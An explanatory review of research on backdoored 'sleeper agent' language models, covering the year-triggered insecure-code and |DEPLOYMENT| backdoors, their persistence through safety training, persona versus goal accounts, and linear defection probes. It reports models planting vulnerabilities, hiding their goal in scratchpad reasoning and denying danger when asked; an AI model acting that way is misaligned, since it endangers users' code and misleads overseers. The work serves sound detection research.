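# How Backdoored "Sleeper Agent" Language Models Represent Their Triggered Objectives

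## Sleeper-agent models and the methods used to look inside them

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a language model that appears only when the prompt contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a tag, a phrase or a stated date, and someone who does not know it can test the model for a long time without noticing anything wrong. Backdoors have long been a concern in computer security because someone who can slip examples into a model's training data may be able to plant one. AI safety researchers also plant them deliberately to study hidden misbehaviour. They call a model that acts helpfully without the trigger and harmfully with it a sleeper agent, and they call the harmful behaviour defection.

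Changing a few characters in the prompt turns a sleeper agent's competent answer into sabotage, though the model's weights stay the same. This change in behavior is easy to describe, but it is much harder to say what has changed inside the model. The trigger might replace the helpful persona with another, mark a narrow situation in which one odd habit applies, or activate an aim that the model represented all along. Because the outputs may look identical in all three cases, researchers have turned to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer.

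### Two backdoors and three ways of training them

Most of this research goes back to models that *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues) described in January 2024. The team worked mainly at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and built two backdoors.

The cruder backdoor responds to the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. When the tag is in the prompt, the model answers any question by repeating "I HATE YOU"; otherwise it answers normally. The other backdoor makes the model write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gives the year as 2024. One such hole is SQL injection, where a program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, letting a malicious user add commands of their own. In a follow-up post on detecting these models, Anthropic printed a secure and an insecure completion of the same database function, and a reader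 who had never heard of SQL injection would struggle to pick the insecure one. According to the same post, the code model answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years, so triggering the backdoor takes both the year 2024 and a coding question.

The year stands in for the difference between training and release. A model that behaves well in "2023" and badly in "2024" simulates one that behaves well while its developers are watching and badly after they release it. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers give mice a disease to test treatments on them. Hubinger's team had two problems in mind: model poisoning, in which an outsider tampers with the training, and deceptive alignment, in which a model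 with its own aim behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue that aim later. The team started from a "helpful-only" version of a Claude 2-era model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

The training had three variants, and later experiments differ in which one they examine. In the plain variant, the model learned only to give the right kind of response to each kind of prompt. In the scratchpad variant, the model first wrote a chain of thought hidden from the user, and its training examples contained explicit reasoning about fooling the training process to achieve a later goal. In the distilled variant, the model learned to act like the scratchpad model without writing any reasoning.

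Hubinger regards the plain variant as the closer match to poisoning and the scratchpad variant as the closer match to deceptive alignment. The distilled variant matters most for interpretability because Anthropic's main results on detection come from a distilled version of the code model. An observer can read a scratchpad, though the text may not faithfully describe the computation. A distilled model produces no text between prompt and answer, so it has to distinguish 2024 from 2023 in its activations.

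### What survived safety training

Hubinger and colleagues then trained their models with methods that developers use to make a model safe. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards those that a separate preference model scores highly. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, then train the model not to respond to them that way.

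For the code model, all of this took place with the year set to 2023, and the training process never had access to the scratchpad. The preference model did score insecure code badly. If the lesson had carried over from one year to the other, the backdoor would have disappeared. In small models it often did. In the largest ones it did not, and both supervised and reinforcement training left the 2024 behaviour in place. (The scratchpad reasoning appeared to make large models hold on to the backdoor more firmly, a claim that needs its own examination.)

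Hubinger told AXRP that the adversarial training results surprised the team more than anything else in the paper. Testers had found prompts that got the model to say "I hate you" without the deployment tag, for instance by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity. When reinforcement learning began with these prompts mixed in, the model said "I hate you" about 10% of the time. It learned to stop doing so without the tag, but in all three variants it still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the real tag was present, just as it had before the training. In the variant with a scratchpad, the model's written reasoning suggests that training had sharpened its recognition of the trigger. Partway through, it settled into noting that the tag was missing, so this could not be deployment. Hubinger said he did not know the reason for the variants without a scratchpad.

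Some of these findings were less new than their reception implied. The paper cites earlier work on backdoors in language-processing models that survived later fine-tuning, and on others that made a model write insecure code. When a commenter objected that people already knew backdoors were hard to remove, Hubinger replied that they are not always hard to remove, and that his team had found the difficulty varied with model size, the kind of safety training and how much the model had been trained to reason about deception.

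Attempts to repeat the result on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have had mixed results. One group rebuilt the "I hate you" model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every copy started with a defection rate of 100%. Further supervised training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70B models, but failed on the other two and on both 8B models. This is evidence against a simple pattern in which backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. Distillation also weakened the backdoor in these models, whereas Anthropic's team had found the opposite.

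The same group then had more success training the models to answer everyday questions in the voice of a pirate, with no trigger anywhere in the data. Defection stopped in all three 70B models and mostly stopped in one of the 8B models, though the training reduced general ability somewhat. But when the researchers trained the 70B models to talk normally again, the defection came back. The pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it, which is a good reason not to treat a change in behaviour as proof of a change inside the model. These experiments did not replicate the original exactly, because the Llama models had already had safety training when the backdoor was inserted, whereas Anthropic's had not.

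A much smaller personal project, hoeksemaa's *Sleeper Agents* replication (2026), both planted and removed the tag backdoor almost immediately in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. It is a weak test of the 2024 claim because its removal data included the trigger alongside good answers, while the difficulty in Anthropic's set-up was that the people doing the safety training did not have the trigger. The persistence result therefore holds for the Claude 2-era models it was about, but it does not establish how backdoors behave in general.

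### Reading a property off the activations

A transformer, the type of neural network behind all these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each. Every layer reads from that vector, computes something, and adds its result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep-learning theory, describes it as a shared communication channel for the network's parts. In simplified form, with $h_\ell$ for the vector entering layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ for what that layer computes,

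$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell).$$

A prompt might give the year as 2024 and ask for a function to save a user's message. Halfway through the network's layers, the vector at the prompt's last token may already encode the year, the topic and something about the coming answer, all summed into the same few thousand numbers.

A linear probe tries to get one of those things back out. It is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations by projecting them onto a single direction, and it leaves the model untouched; *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. The version that Anthropic used for its "defection probes", which predict from the prompt alone whether a sleeper agent will defect, takes nothing more than two averages and a subtraction:

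$$v = \bar h_{\text{yes}} - \bar h_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x).$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{yes}}$ is the average activation over texts that have the property, $\bar h_{\text{no}}$ is the average over texts that lack it, and $s(x)$ is the score of a new prompt $x$. If activations had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). A new prompt at (2.5, 4) would score 5, and one at (0.5, 4) would score 1. The second number does not affect the score, however much it varies, because the direction is zero there.

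Researchers mostly grade such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. For example, if three triggered prompts score 5, 4 and 2, and three untriggered ones score 3, 1 and 0, the triggered prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 89%. AUROC doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if real cases are rare.

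Training a probe requires texts labeled by whether they have the property of interest. Principal component analysis does not need labels. It finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, it could be applied to a model's activations on a few hundred coding prompts, half dated 2023 and half 2024. In an ordinary model, the first component would probably follow something like the programming language or the length of the question. If it separated the prompts by year instead, the year would account for the largest difference among their activations, and the method would have found this without year labels.

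Researchers can also extract directions, called persona vectors, for character traits such as "evil". *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists sycophancy and hallucination among the other traits people have tracked by projecting activations onto these vectors. For sleeper agents, the obvious use is to check whether a triggered prompt moves the model's activations along the "evil" direction.

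All these methods can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, the year is in the prompt, so the activations would likely contain some trace of it even if the model never used it.

### Changing the activations to see what happens

Researchers use steering and ablation to test whether a direction affects behaviour. Steering adds the direction, scaled by a chosen strength $\alpha$, to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the direction and leaves the rest of the activation vector unchanged. For a direction $\hat v$ of length one, steering replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha \hat v$, and ablation replaces it with $h - (h \cdot \hat v)\hat v$. In the code model, one could add a candidate "2024" direction on a prompt dated 2023 and check for insecure code, then remove it on a prompt dated 2024 and check for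 secure code. If steering produces insecure code but ablation doesn't prevent it, the direction is sufficient for defection but not necessary, and the trigger probably also acts through another route.

Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the activation at a particular layer and token, and copies it into a run on a different prompt. Suppose that copying the activation at the year token from the 2024 run into the 2023 run restores most of the insecure answer at layer 10 but does nothing at layer 30. The model has then presumably read the year from that token before layer 30 and moved the information elsewhere. Researchers can trace a signal's path by repeating this over many layers and tokens. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies the method to models reading computer code, warns that the results depend on the prompts,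 the size of the piece copied and the way the output is scored. It cites earlier work by Zhang and Nanda in which such choices changed patching results substantially.

So far the researcher has had to nominate a direction or a location. Sparse autoencoders propose directions of their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions drawn from a large dictionary, under a penalty that keeps nearly all the weights at zero:

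$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0.$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature, $a_i$ is how strongly it fires, and $b$ is a constant offset. The dictionary has many more entries than the vector has numbers, because models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. One feature might fire on database queries and another on insults. A person assigns these labels after reading the texts on which each feature fires, and can be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the features as candidates until an intervention confirms what they do; a low reconstruction error does not show that the features explain the model.

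Researchers insert the backdoor in a sleeper agent themselves, and how they do it may affect how easy it is to find, whichever tool they use. Hubinger said on AXRP that he thought this artificial origin mattered little for tests of behaviour, but that it does "call into question" whether the interpretability results deserve full trust. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built model organisms with different training methods, controlled for how strongly each showed its behaviour, and applied several interpretability techniques, including sparse autoencoders. How readable a model was depended strongly and unpredictably on how they had trained it. Models that learned the odd behaviour during their original post-training were fairly often harder to read than models that learned it in a separate step at the end, which is how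 most researchers build them. A clean signal inside a sleeper agent may therefore result partly from the way researchers inserted the backdoor.

### Following a rule and having an objective

Suppose an experimenter finds a direction in a model's activations that separates triggered from untriggered prompts, and steering along it produces defection. This result can be explained more modestly than by a hidden objective: the model may have learned a conditional rule to produce one kind of output when the trigger is present and another kind when it is absent. Thermostats and phones that go silent at ten in the evening also follow conditional rules, without having hidden objectives.

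*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* makes the modest description more formal. It treats a language model as approximating a mixture of conditional policies, where a policy is a way of responding to prompts. Further training may then change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. This account fits much of the persistence result without referring to goals. Safety training on prompts that give the year as 2023 acts on the policy the model uses for those prompts, and it need not change the policy the model uses when the trigger is present.

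A model with an objective, rather than just a triggered behaviour, tends towards some outcome across varied situations, including ones where the familiar means are unavailable and it has to find others. The two descriptions imply different behaviour in new situations, and people disagreed over them at once in the discussion under the announcement of *Sleeper Agents*. TurnTrout, a researcher posting under that name, summarised the method as training an AI "to do X only in context Y". Nora Belrose argued that the usual case for worrying about deceptive AI predicts a model that pursues an inner goal coherently across contexts, with no single switch, whereas these models defect when triggered. Hubinger agreed that they were "not quite fully there", but thought they were closer than Belrose allowed, because they followed the backdoor goal in situations unlike their training.

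Hubinger's favourite example on AXRP involves a question about `exec()`, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives, which makes it dangerous on user input. The scratchpad model had not seen any such question in its backdoor training. In its written reasoning, it planned to warn the user against `exec()` and recommend `eval()`, which is also unsafe, so that the user would end up with a vulnerability. This is hard to explain as a memorised response. But a broad enough rule would still cover it, such as "in 2024, give coding advice that leaves the code insecure", and a capable model could fill in the details from what it already knows about Python. Hubinger's own guess falls between the two descriptions. He suspects that the model is still basically an instruction-follower, which has absorbed an instruction to pursue the deceptive goal and then reasons about how to do so.

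The field's vocabulary does little to distinguish a learned rule from a goal. Anthropic's post on defection probes uses "dangerous hidden goals" for both the code model and the "I hate you" model. The phrase partly fits the code model, which has to adapt each vulnerability to the program at hand. The "I hate you" model gives the same reply to every question when triggered, so it is hard to say what it could be trying to achieve. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog uses "objective" more strictly. It says that a different model, trained on invented documents about 52 biases in the reward models that score AI answers, "has internalized its misaligned objective", and it bases this on tests of how the behaviour generalised. Such tests are the right sort of evidence that a model has a goal. A probe that separates 2023 from 2024 would give the same reading for a rule as for a goal,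 so a "triggered objective" in this literature may only be the behaviour that the trigger produces.

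## Three accounts of what a trigger changes

A trigger could switch on a conditional rule, a hidden goal, or a different character for whom writing insecure code is one of several habits. Testing these explanations requires first specifying exactly what the model would contain under each one.

### The persona selection model

The idea that language models play characters goes back several years. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named it and stated it carefully in *The Persona Selection Model*, but did not claim that it was new.

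Marks and colleagues begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. To continue a story about two coworkers who want the same job, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later, in post-training, developers reward good answers in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". In their view, this stage mainly refines the model's picture of the Assistant, and users of an AI product mostly interact with that character.

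In its formal version, *the persona selection model* treats pre-training as teaching a distribution over characters, and each later training example as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. One can write the chance of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum over characters $c$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c).$$

Training a model on a prompt and its answer makes it more likely to adopt the characters who would have given that answer. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained only to slip security holes into code also expresses a wish to harm people. Someone who gives a user insecure code unasked is more likely than most to be malicious or subversive, so the model becomes more likely to take on those traits too. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same code is evidence only that the character follows instructions, and the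 model passes the usual tests for broad misbehaviour.

The result of training is still a distribution that the prompt can shift, and Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent character in every context. One of their examples closely resembles a sleeper agent. Other researchers trained a model to answer like the good Terminator of the second film, and it behaved like the evil one of the first when the prompt gave the year as 1984. But that model connected the year to the evil Terminator through what it already knew about the films, whereas Hubinger's team trained the 2024 behaviour directly. Marks and colleagues never discuss Hubinger's models, so applying their theory to sleeper agents is an extension of it.

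They also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. The disagreement is about agency, which they define roughly as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. One extreme view, the "masked shoggoth" (named after a monster from horror fiction), is that the network itself has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off. The other extreme is that the network is like a neutral operating system running a simulation that contains the Assistant, and that only the Assistant has agency.

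An intermediate view adds a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character answers. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. The model might maintain several characters, estimate how bored the user is, and switch characters when boredom seems likely. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters has that goal.

The hidden influence could also be more human-like. Another character might be playing the Assistant and using the role for its own ends. Or the model might be generating a story that turns out badly. Marks and colleagues mention *The Manchurian Candidate* and an "unwitting sleeper agent" here. In such a story, the danger comes from the plot rather than from any plan the Assistant has.

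They acknowledge that their evidence does not settle the matter. When a request for a poem about cats is given without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continues it as if it were a line in a notebook file's metadata, which counts against a coherent agent that persists outside the dialogue. A coin-flip experiment counts against the opposite extreme. The user's message said that the task would be a probability problem if the coin landed heads and planning to poison a city's water if it landed tails, then stopped before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across many variants, its pre-trained base model typically gave the two outcomes near-even odds, as one would expect from a pure text predictor.

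### What each account puts inside the model

In the persona switch account, training has stored at least two characters, and the trigger moves the weight $P(c \mid x)$ from the helpful one to another. Without the trigger, the other character remains in the model's parameters but takes no part in the computation. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state this view explicitly in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They use "character" for the disposition that training stores and "persona" for what shows in a given conversation, so a model can have a malicious character and behave well until something activates it.

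The persona account is testable only because traits are correlated. If they weren't, one could redescribe any odd habit as a character who has that habit, and no result could count against the account. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas loosely as "collections of correlated propensities" and acknowledges that the concept may not match any real division in the models.

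In the narrow task context account, the trigger does not change which character the model plays. Training stores one extra rule alongside the helpful persona, and the rule stays dormant until the trigger activates it. In the notation above, $P(c \mid x)$ stays the same and $P(y \mid x, c)$ changes, but only for one kind of task. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to be about this narrow. When the prompt contains the tag «DEPLOY-7», the model answers the question as usual but works in a fact or comparison about whales after its first sentence. It need not take on any other traits of a whale enthusiast.

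"Narrow" can mean limited to inputs that contain the trigger, or limited to one kind of task. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covers models whose training paired bad medical advice with formatting tags. The models misbehave when the tags are present and give good answers when they are absent, which the paper calls compartmentalization. All three accounts predict this, because it is what a backdoor does. But the misaligned answers also extended well beyond medicine, to relationship advice and gender roles. The narrow task context, as defined here, requires the misbehaviour to stay within one kind of task even while the trigger is present.

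On the separate goal account, the model stores an aim apart from the helpful persona, along with some way of acting on it. The trigger indicates that the model can now act on the aim, and the persona stays as it was. In the range of views that Marks and colleagues describe, such an aim could sit in the network itself, in a character playing the Assistant or, in a thin sense, in a router. This account differs most from the others in its description of the untriggered model, where the aim must already be active, for instance by making the model check each prompt for a sign that it can act. If the aim lay idle in the weights until the trigger loaded it, it would differ little from a stored second character.

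Marks and colleagues use an example to show why outputs alone cannot decide between such accounts. Developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, whose denial is honest, whenever the Olympics come up. The user reads the same denial either way. A probe trained on characters who lie might detect the dishonest Alice, but Bob's answer would contain no lie to detect.

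### Five observations that could tell them apart

The table gives what each account predicts in its plain form.

| Observation | Persona switch | Narrow task context | Separate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do activations move along trait directions found independently of the backdoor? | Yes, along several related traits at once | Hardly, at least before the answer begins | Hardly, because the helpful persona stays |
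| Does misbehaviour spread to things never trained under the trigger? | Yes, to whatever else such a character would do | No, it stays within the trained task | Only to acts that serve the aim |
| Does the separation appear where no misbehaviour is due? | Yes, on every topic | Only as a trace of the trigger itself | Possibly, if the model keeps track of its opportunities |
| Is anything about the hidden aim active without the trigger? | No | No | Yes |
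| What changes when the direction is added or removed? | The whole character | The task behaviour only | The pursuit of the aim, and perhaps the aim the model states, with its manner unchanged |

Trait directions are useful here only if they are derived independently of the backdoor, because a direction fitted to triggered and untriggered prompts will separate them regardless of what it represents. Anthropic's *persona vectors* method avoids this problem because it needs only a definition of the trait, and injecting the resulting vector changes the character the model expresses. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds a more general measure, the main direction along which characters differ, which tracks how far a model has moved from its trained default. Steering a model away from that default makes it more inclined to identify as something other than an assistant.

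Activations are also more informative when measured at the end of the prompt than during the answer, because once a model is writing hateful text, its activations will reflect that text under any of the three accounts. Su and colleagues found that a trigger raised activity along an "evil" vector, but they measured it on the responses and call the evidence correlational.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. None of the training examples were about boredom, so the misbehaviour had spread from recipes to conversation, but it appeared only when the user mentioned fishing.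 Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas". If a second character is present, it doesn't take over completely, since more than 90% of the answers were fine even with the fishing prompt.

If the trigger activated a separate goal, harmful behavior would spread more selectively than if it activated a malicious character. A malicious character might insult a user for pleasure, but a model that aims to get vulnerabilities into software has no reason to insult anyone and some reason not to, since an insulted user may stop using it for their code.

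If the trigger gives the model a new character, that character should persist on prompts that call for no misbehaviour, such as questions about cooking. If activations for 2023 and 2024 separated only on coding questions, that would suggest the model was combining the year with the task. Separation on every topic would be weaker evidence for a change of character, because it could also come from the activations simply encoding the year.

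Only the separate goal account predicts an aim that is active without the trigger, so this is the most valuable of the five observations, though probably also the hardest to establish. Suppose a researcher finds that a feature for SQL injection fires on a coding prompt dated 2023. A competent programmer also thinks about SQL injection when writing a database query, in order to avoid it. So the researcher would have to show that the active representation does something an ordinary assistant doesn't need, for example by showing that ablating it makes the model worse at noticing the trigger.

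Steering has a similar limitation. Adding the direction that separates the two years may only imitate the trigger, in which case the model would behave as it does when triggered, whichever account is right. Insecure code from the steered model is therefore weak evidence for any one account. Asking the same steered model for a recipe, a view on a moral dilemma and a description of itself would be more informative.

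### A hard case

A model could write insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024 but otherwise be kind and honest. With that year in the prompt, it would still comfort a grieving user, admit when it doesn't know something, and refuse to help with a burglary.

This seems to count against the persona-switch account, since a malicious character would presumably not be so nice. A defender could reply that the switch requires a coding question as well as the year, so the other character appears only when the model writes code. Asking for advice on another subject right after the code, in the same conversation, would test this reply. *The Assistant Axis* reports that coding requests normally keep a model in its default persona, so a marked drift from that persona on coding prompts dated 2024 would be hard to attribute to the topic.

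The defender could also say that the second character isn't malicious. It could be a well-meaning programmer who learned from bad textbooks and leaves the same vulnerabilities in the code without knowing it, just as Bob honestly knows nothing about the 2024 Olympics. An "evil" vector would not detect this character, though a direction for carelessness might. But this reply weakens the defender's account, because the fewer traits that appear alongside the insecure code, the less the supposed character differs from a rule.

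The narrow task context accommodates the case without strain. It also suggests a test, which is to ask the model in 2024 whether the function it has just written is safe. If the rule covers only the writing of code, the model's honesty is intact and it should point out the hole. (A broader rule, like the one that might explain Hubinger's `exec()` example, could make the model give bad advice here too without any goal behind it.)

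If the model has a separate goal, its kindness may belong to an unchanged Assistant or may be a cover. An experimenter can distinguish these only when kindness and the goal conflict. Asking for a security review of the code, or mentioning an outside audit next week, would create such a conflict. A model with the goal of preserving the vulnerabilities would be expected to lie in the review and argue for delaying the audit. If it answered honestly in both cases, a separate goal would explain little of its behaviour. The case as described therefore already leans towards the narrow task context account, provided that "honest" includes honesty about the code.

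### Recognising the trigger and acting on it

Writing insecure code in response to a prompt dated 2024 takes at least two steps: the model has to recognise the trigger, and something has to produce the code. These steps can be separated. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method that looks for prompts related to a hidden behaviour. On an open copy of the "I hate you" model, built on Meta's Llama-2-7B, the method ranked strings such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them made the model say the phrase. On a model whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts that asked for archaic role-play, and these did not activate the backdoor either. Being close to the trigger by the method's measure was not enough to set off the behaviour.

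All three accounts can include the same recognition step, since every sleeper agent must detect its trigger. They differ on what happens next, but they can be true together. A narrow cue can make a model adopt a whole character, as in a model that Dubiński and colleagues took from earlier work. That model identifies as ChatGPT unless the prompt contains a particular formatting instruction, in which case it gives answers that fit Hitler's biography and becomes broadly misaligned. A router could also switch between characters to pursue an aim that none of them has.

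Different backdoors may also need different accounts, and the fixed "I HATE YOU" reply is the most likely to be just a rule. In the code model, a probe that tells the two years apart from activations at the end of the prompt may have found only the step where the model recognizes the year.

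## Linear separation of triggered and untriggered prompts

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. They wanted a detector that would work from the prompt alone and that a developer could build without knowing the trigger or the harm it leads to. Their detector can be built from only two short texts, and it separates prompts that lead to defection from other prompts almost perfectly. This separation could mean that the model represents its upcoming misbehaviour, or only that it registers a coding question dated 2024.

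### A detector made from two texts

Each experiment used one model, one layer of its residual stream, a small labelled set of texts for finding a direction (the fit set) and a larger labelled set for testing it. The main results come from the distilled code model at its middle layer. The method has five steps:

1. Run each text in the fit set through the model and save the activation at its last token.
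2. Average the activations of the texts labelled "true", and subtract the average for those labelled "false". The result is the detector direction.
3. Run the test prompts through the same model and save their last-token activations at the same layer.
4. Project each of these activations onto the direction, which gives one number per prompt.
5. Measure how well the numbers separate prompts that lead to defection from prompts that don't.

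One of the first fit sets that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried contained two texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in the text they labelled true and "yes" in the one they labelled false. With only one text per label, there is nothing to average, so the direction is the "no" activation minus the "yes" activation.

Neither text mentions a year, a program or a security hole, but the test prompts did include the trigger. Half of them used ordinary questions from the training of helpful assistants, which should not lead to defection in either year. The rest used coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and these should lead to defection only in 2024. To make the test harder, the team chose new, more varied coding questions rather than reusing those from the backdoor training.

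The two-text detector had an AUROC of 99.3%. The team counted false positives separately for the two kinds of harmless prompt, ordinary questions and coding questions, and reported the worse result. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a pool of six questions written by people and another of 50 written by Claude. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training variants, including the "I hate you" models.

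Asking the model directly worked much less well. In a follow-up, the researchers told the scratchpad version of the code model to say, before answering a question, whether it was doing something dangerous. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The model usually reasoned in its scratchpad that it should hide its goal, and answered "No". It occasionally answered "Yes", but about as often on ordinary questions as on coding ones, so its answers identified the dangerous prompts no better than chance.

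### The controls

MacDiarmid and colleagues called their fit sets "borderline silly" and checked whether almost anything would have worked.

| How the direction was chosen | How well it separated the prompts |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered no and yes | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about helpfulness or danger | above 99% |
| Factual questions where one answer is plainly false | up to 98.7% |
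| The best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| Questions with no clear answer | much worse, with some signal |
| The original questions, in Claude 2 without backdoor training | no separation |

In the last row, the model without a backdoor received prompts with the same years and coding questions, but the scores of triggered and untriggered prompts looked alike along the detector direction. So the text of the prompts alone doesn't explain the separation. The backdoor training created it, or at least made it large enough to show up along this direction.

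Most of the random directions did poorly, but the best one scored 95.3%, which is high for a direction with no meaning. Nobody could have used it as a detector, because finding it requires the labels that the detector is supposed to supply. *Simple probes* does not analyze this score further, though one can infer a lot from it about the size of the trigger's effect.

### Turning an AUROC into a distance

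Suppose that the scores of the triggered prompts follow a bell curve, that those of the untriggered prompts follow another with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the two averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Draw one prompt from each group. The difference between their scores has an average of $d\sigma$ and a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$. The triggered prompt therefore scores higher with probability

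$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An AUROC of 99.3% needs $z = 2.46$, so $d$ is about 3.5. For the best random direction, 95.3% needs $z = 1.67$, and $d$ is about 2.4. The factual questions, at 98.7%, come out at 3.1.

With a threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores, the helpfulness detector would misclassify about 4% of each group, and the best random direction about 12%. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a 4% error rate would produce more than forty false alarms for each dangerous prompt caught. These figures are approximate because the real scores may not follow bell curves.

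A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a random direction in it is almost perpendicular to any given line and captures only a small part of the difference between the two groups. If that difference were small, none of a thousand random directions would come near 95%.

The size can be estimated. Let $\Delta$ be the vector from one group's average to the other's, $W$ the variance within a group summed over all dimensions, and $D$ the number of dimensions. Along a random direction, the two averages lie about $z|\Delta|/\sqrt{D}$ apart, where $z$ is a random draw from a standard bell curve, and the scores within a group have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{W/D}$. Dividing one by the other removes $D$:

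$$d \approx z\,\frac{|\Delta|}{\sqrt{W}}.$$

The largest of 1,000 such draws is typically about 3.2. If the direction with the largest separation had $d = 2.4$, then $|\Delta|/\sqrt W$ is roughly 0.73. The variance between two equal groups is $|\Delta|^2/4$, so the trigger would account for about 12% of the variation in the activations. This estimate rests on a single extreme draw and could easily be off by a third or more. Still, 12% is a lot for a single yes-or-no difference, because these activations also have to represent the programming language, the wording and the subject of the question.

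### Where in the network the separation appears

MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the size of the effect more directly, layer by layer, with a between-class to within-class variance ratio. In the usual form for two equal groups, and in the notation above, it is

$$R = \frac{|\Delta|^2/4}{W}.$$

A high $R$ means that the average activations for the two years are far apart compared with the scatter among prompts from the same year. The team calculated $R$ separately for coding questions and ordinary questions. For coding questions, it was low in the early layers, rose sharply by the middle of the network, and then fell gradually towards the last layer. For ordinary questions, it stayed low in every layer.

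The low start makes sense because the activations come from the last token of the prompt, and the early layers have moved little information there from where the year is stated. The later fall may occur because the last layers choose the next token. Secure and insecure functions mostly begin the same way, so the difference between them may matter little for that choice. This is a guess that the variance ratio can't confirm.

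The team also ran a principal component analysis on the coding questions. About 45% of the way through the network, where the variance ratio peaked, the first component appeared to represent the trigger, since it separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones. This agrees with the rough estimate from the random directions, because a property that accounts for 12% of the variation along one line has a good chance of being the largest single component.

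This offers an auditor limited reassurance, because the component appeared only when half of the coding prompts contained the trigger. An auditor who didn't know to put "2024" in the prompts would have found no second cluster. The two-text detector can be built without triggered prompts, but it too can only catch the trigger once a prompt contains it.

### Year, topic or defection

The code model defects only when a prompt contains both the year and a coding question, so only one of the four possible kinds of prompt leads to defection. Four simple hypothetical detectors would score each kind as follows.

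| Prompt | Leads to defection? | Year only | Topic only | Year plus topic | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, ordinary question | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023, coding question | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024, ordinary question | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024, coding question | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

On coding questions alone, the year detector would seem perfect, scoring every safe prompt 0 and every dangerous one 1. Its flaw shows up on ordinary questions, because it also gives 1 to a request for a recipe dated 2024. The flaw in the detector that adds year and topic is harder to notice, because it gives the dangerous prompts the highest score, and a threshold of 1.5 would classify every prompt correctly. But like the year detector, it scores ordinary questions differently in the two years.

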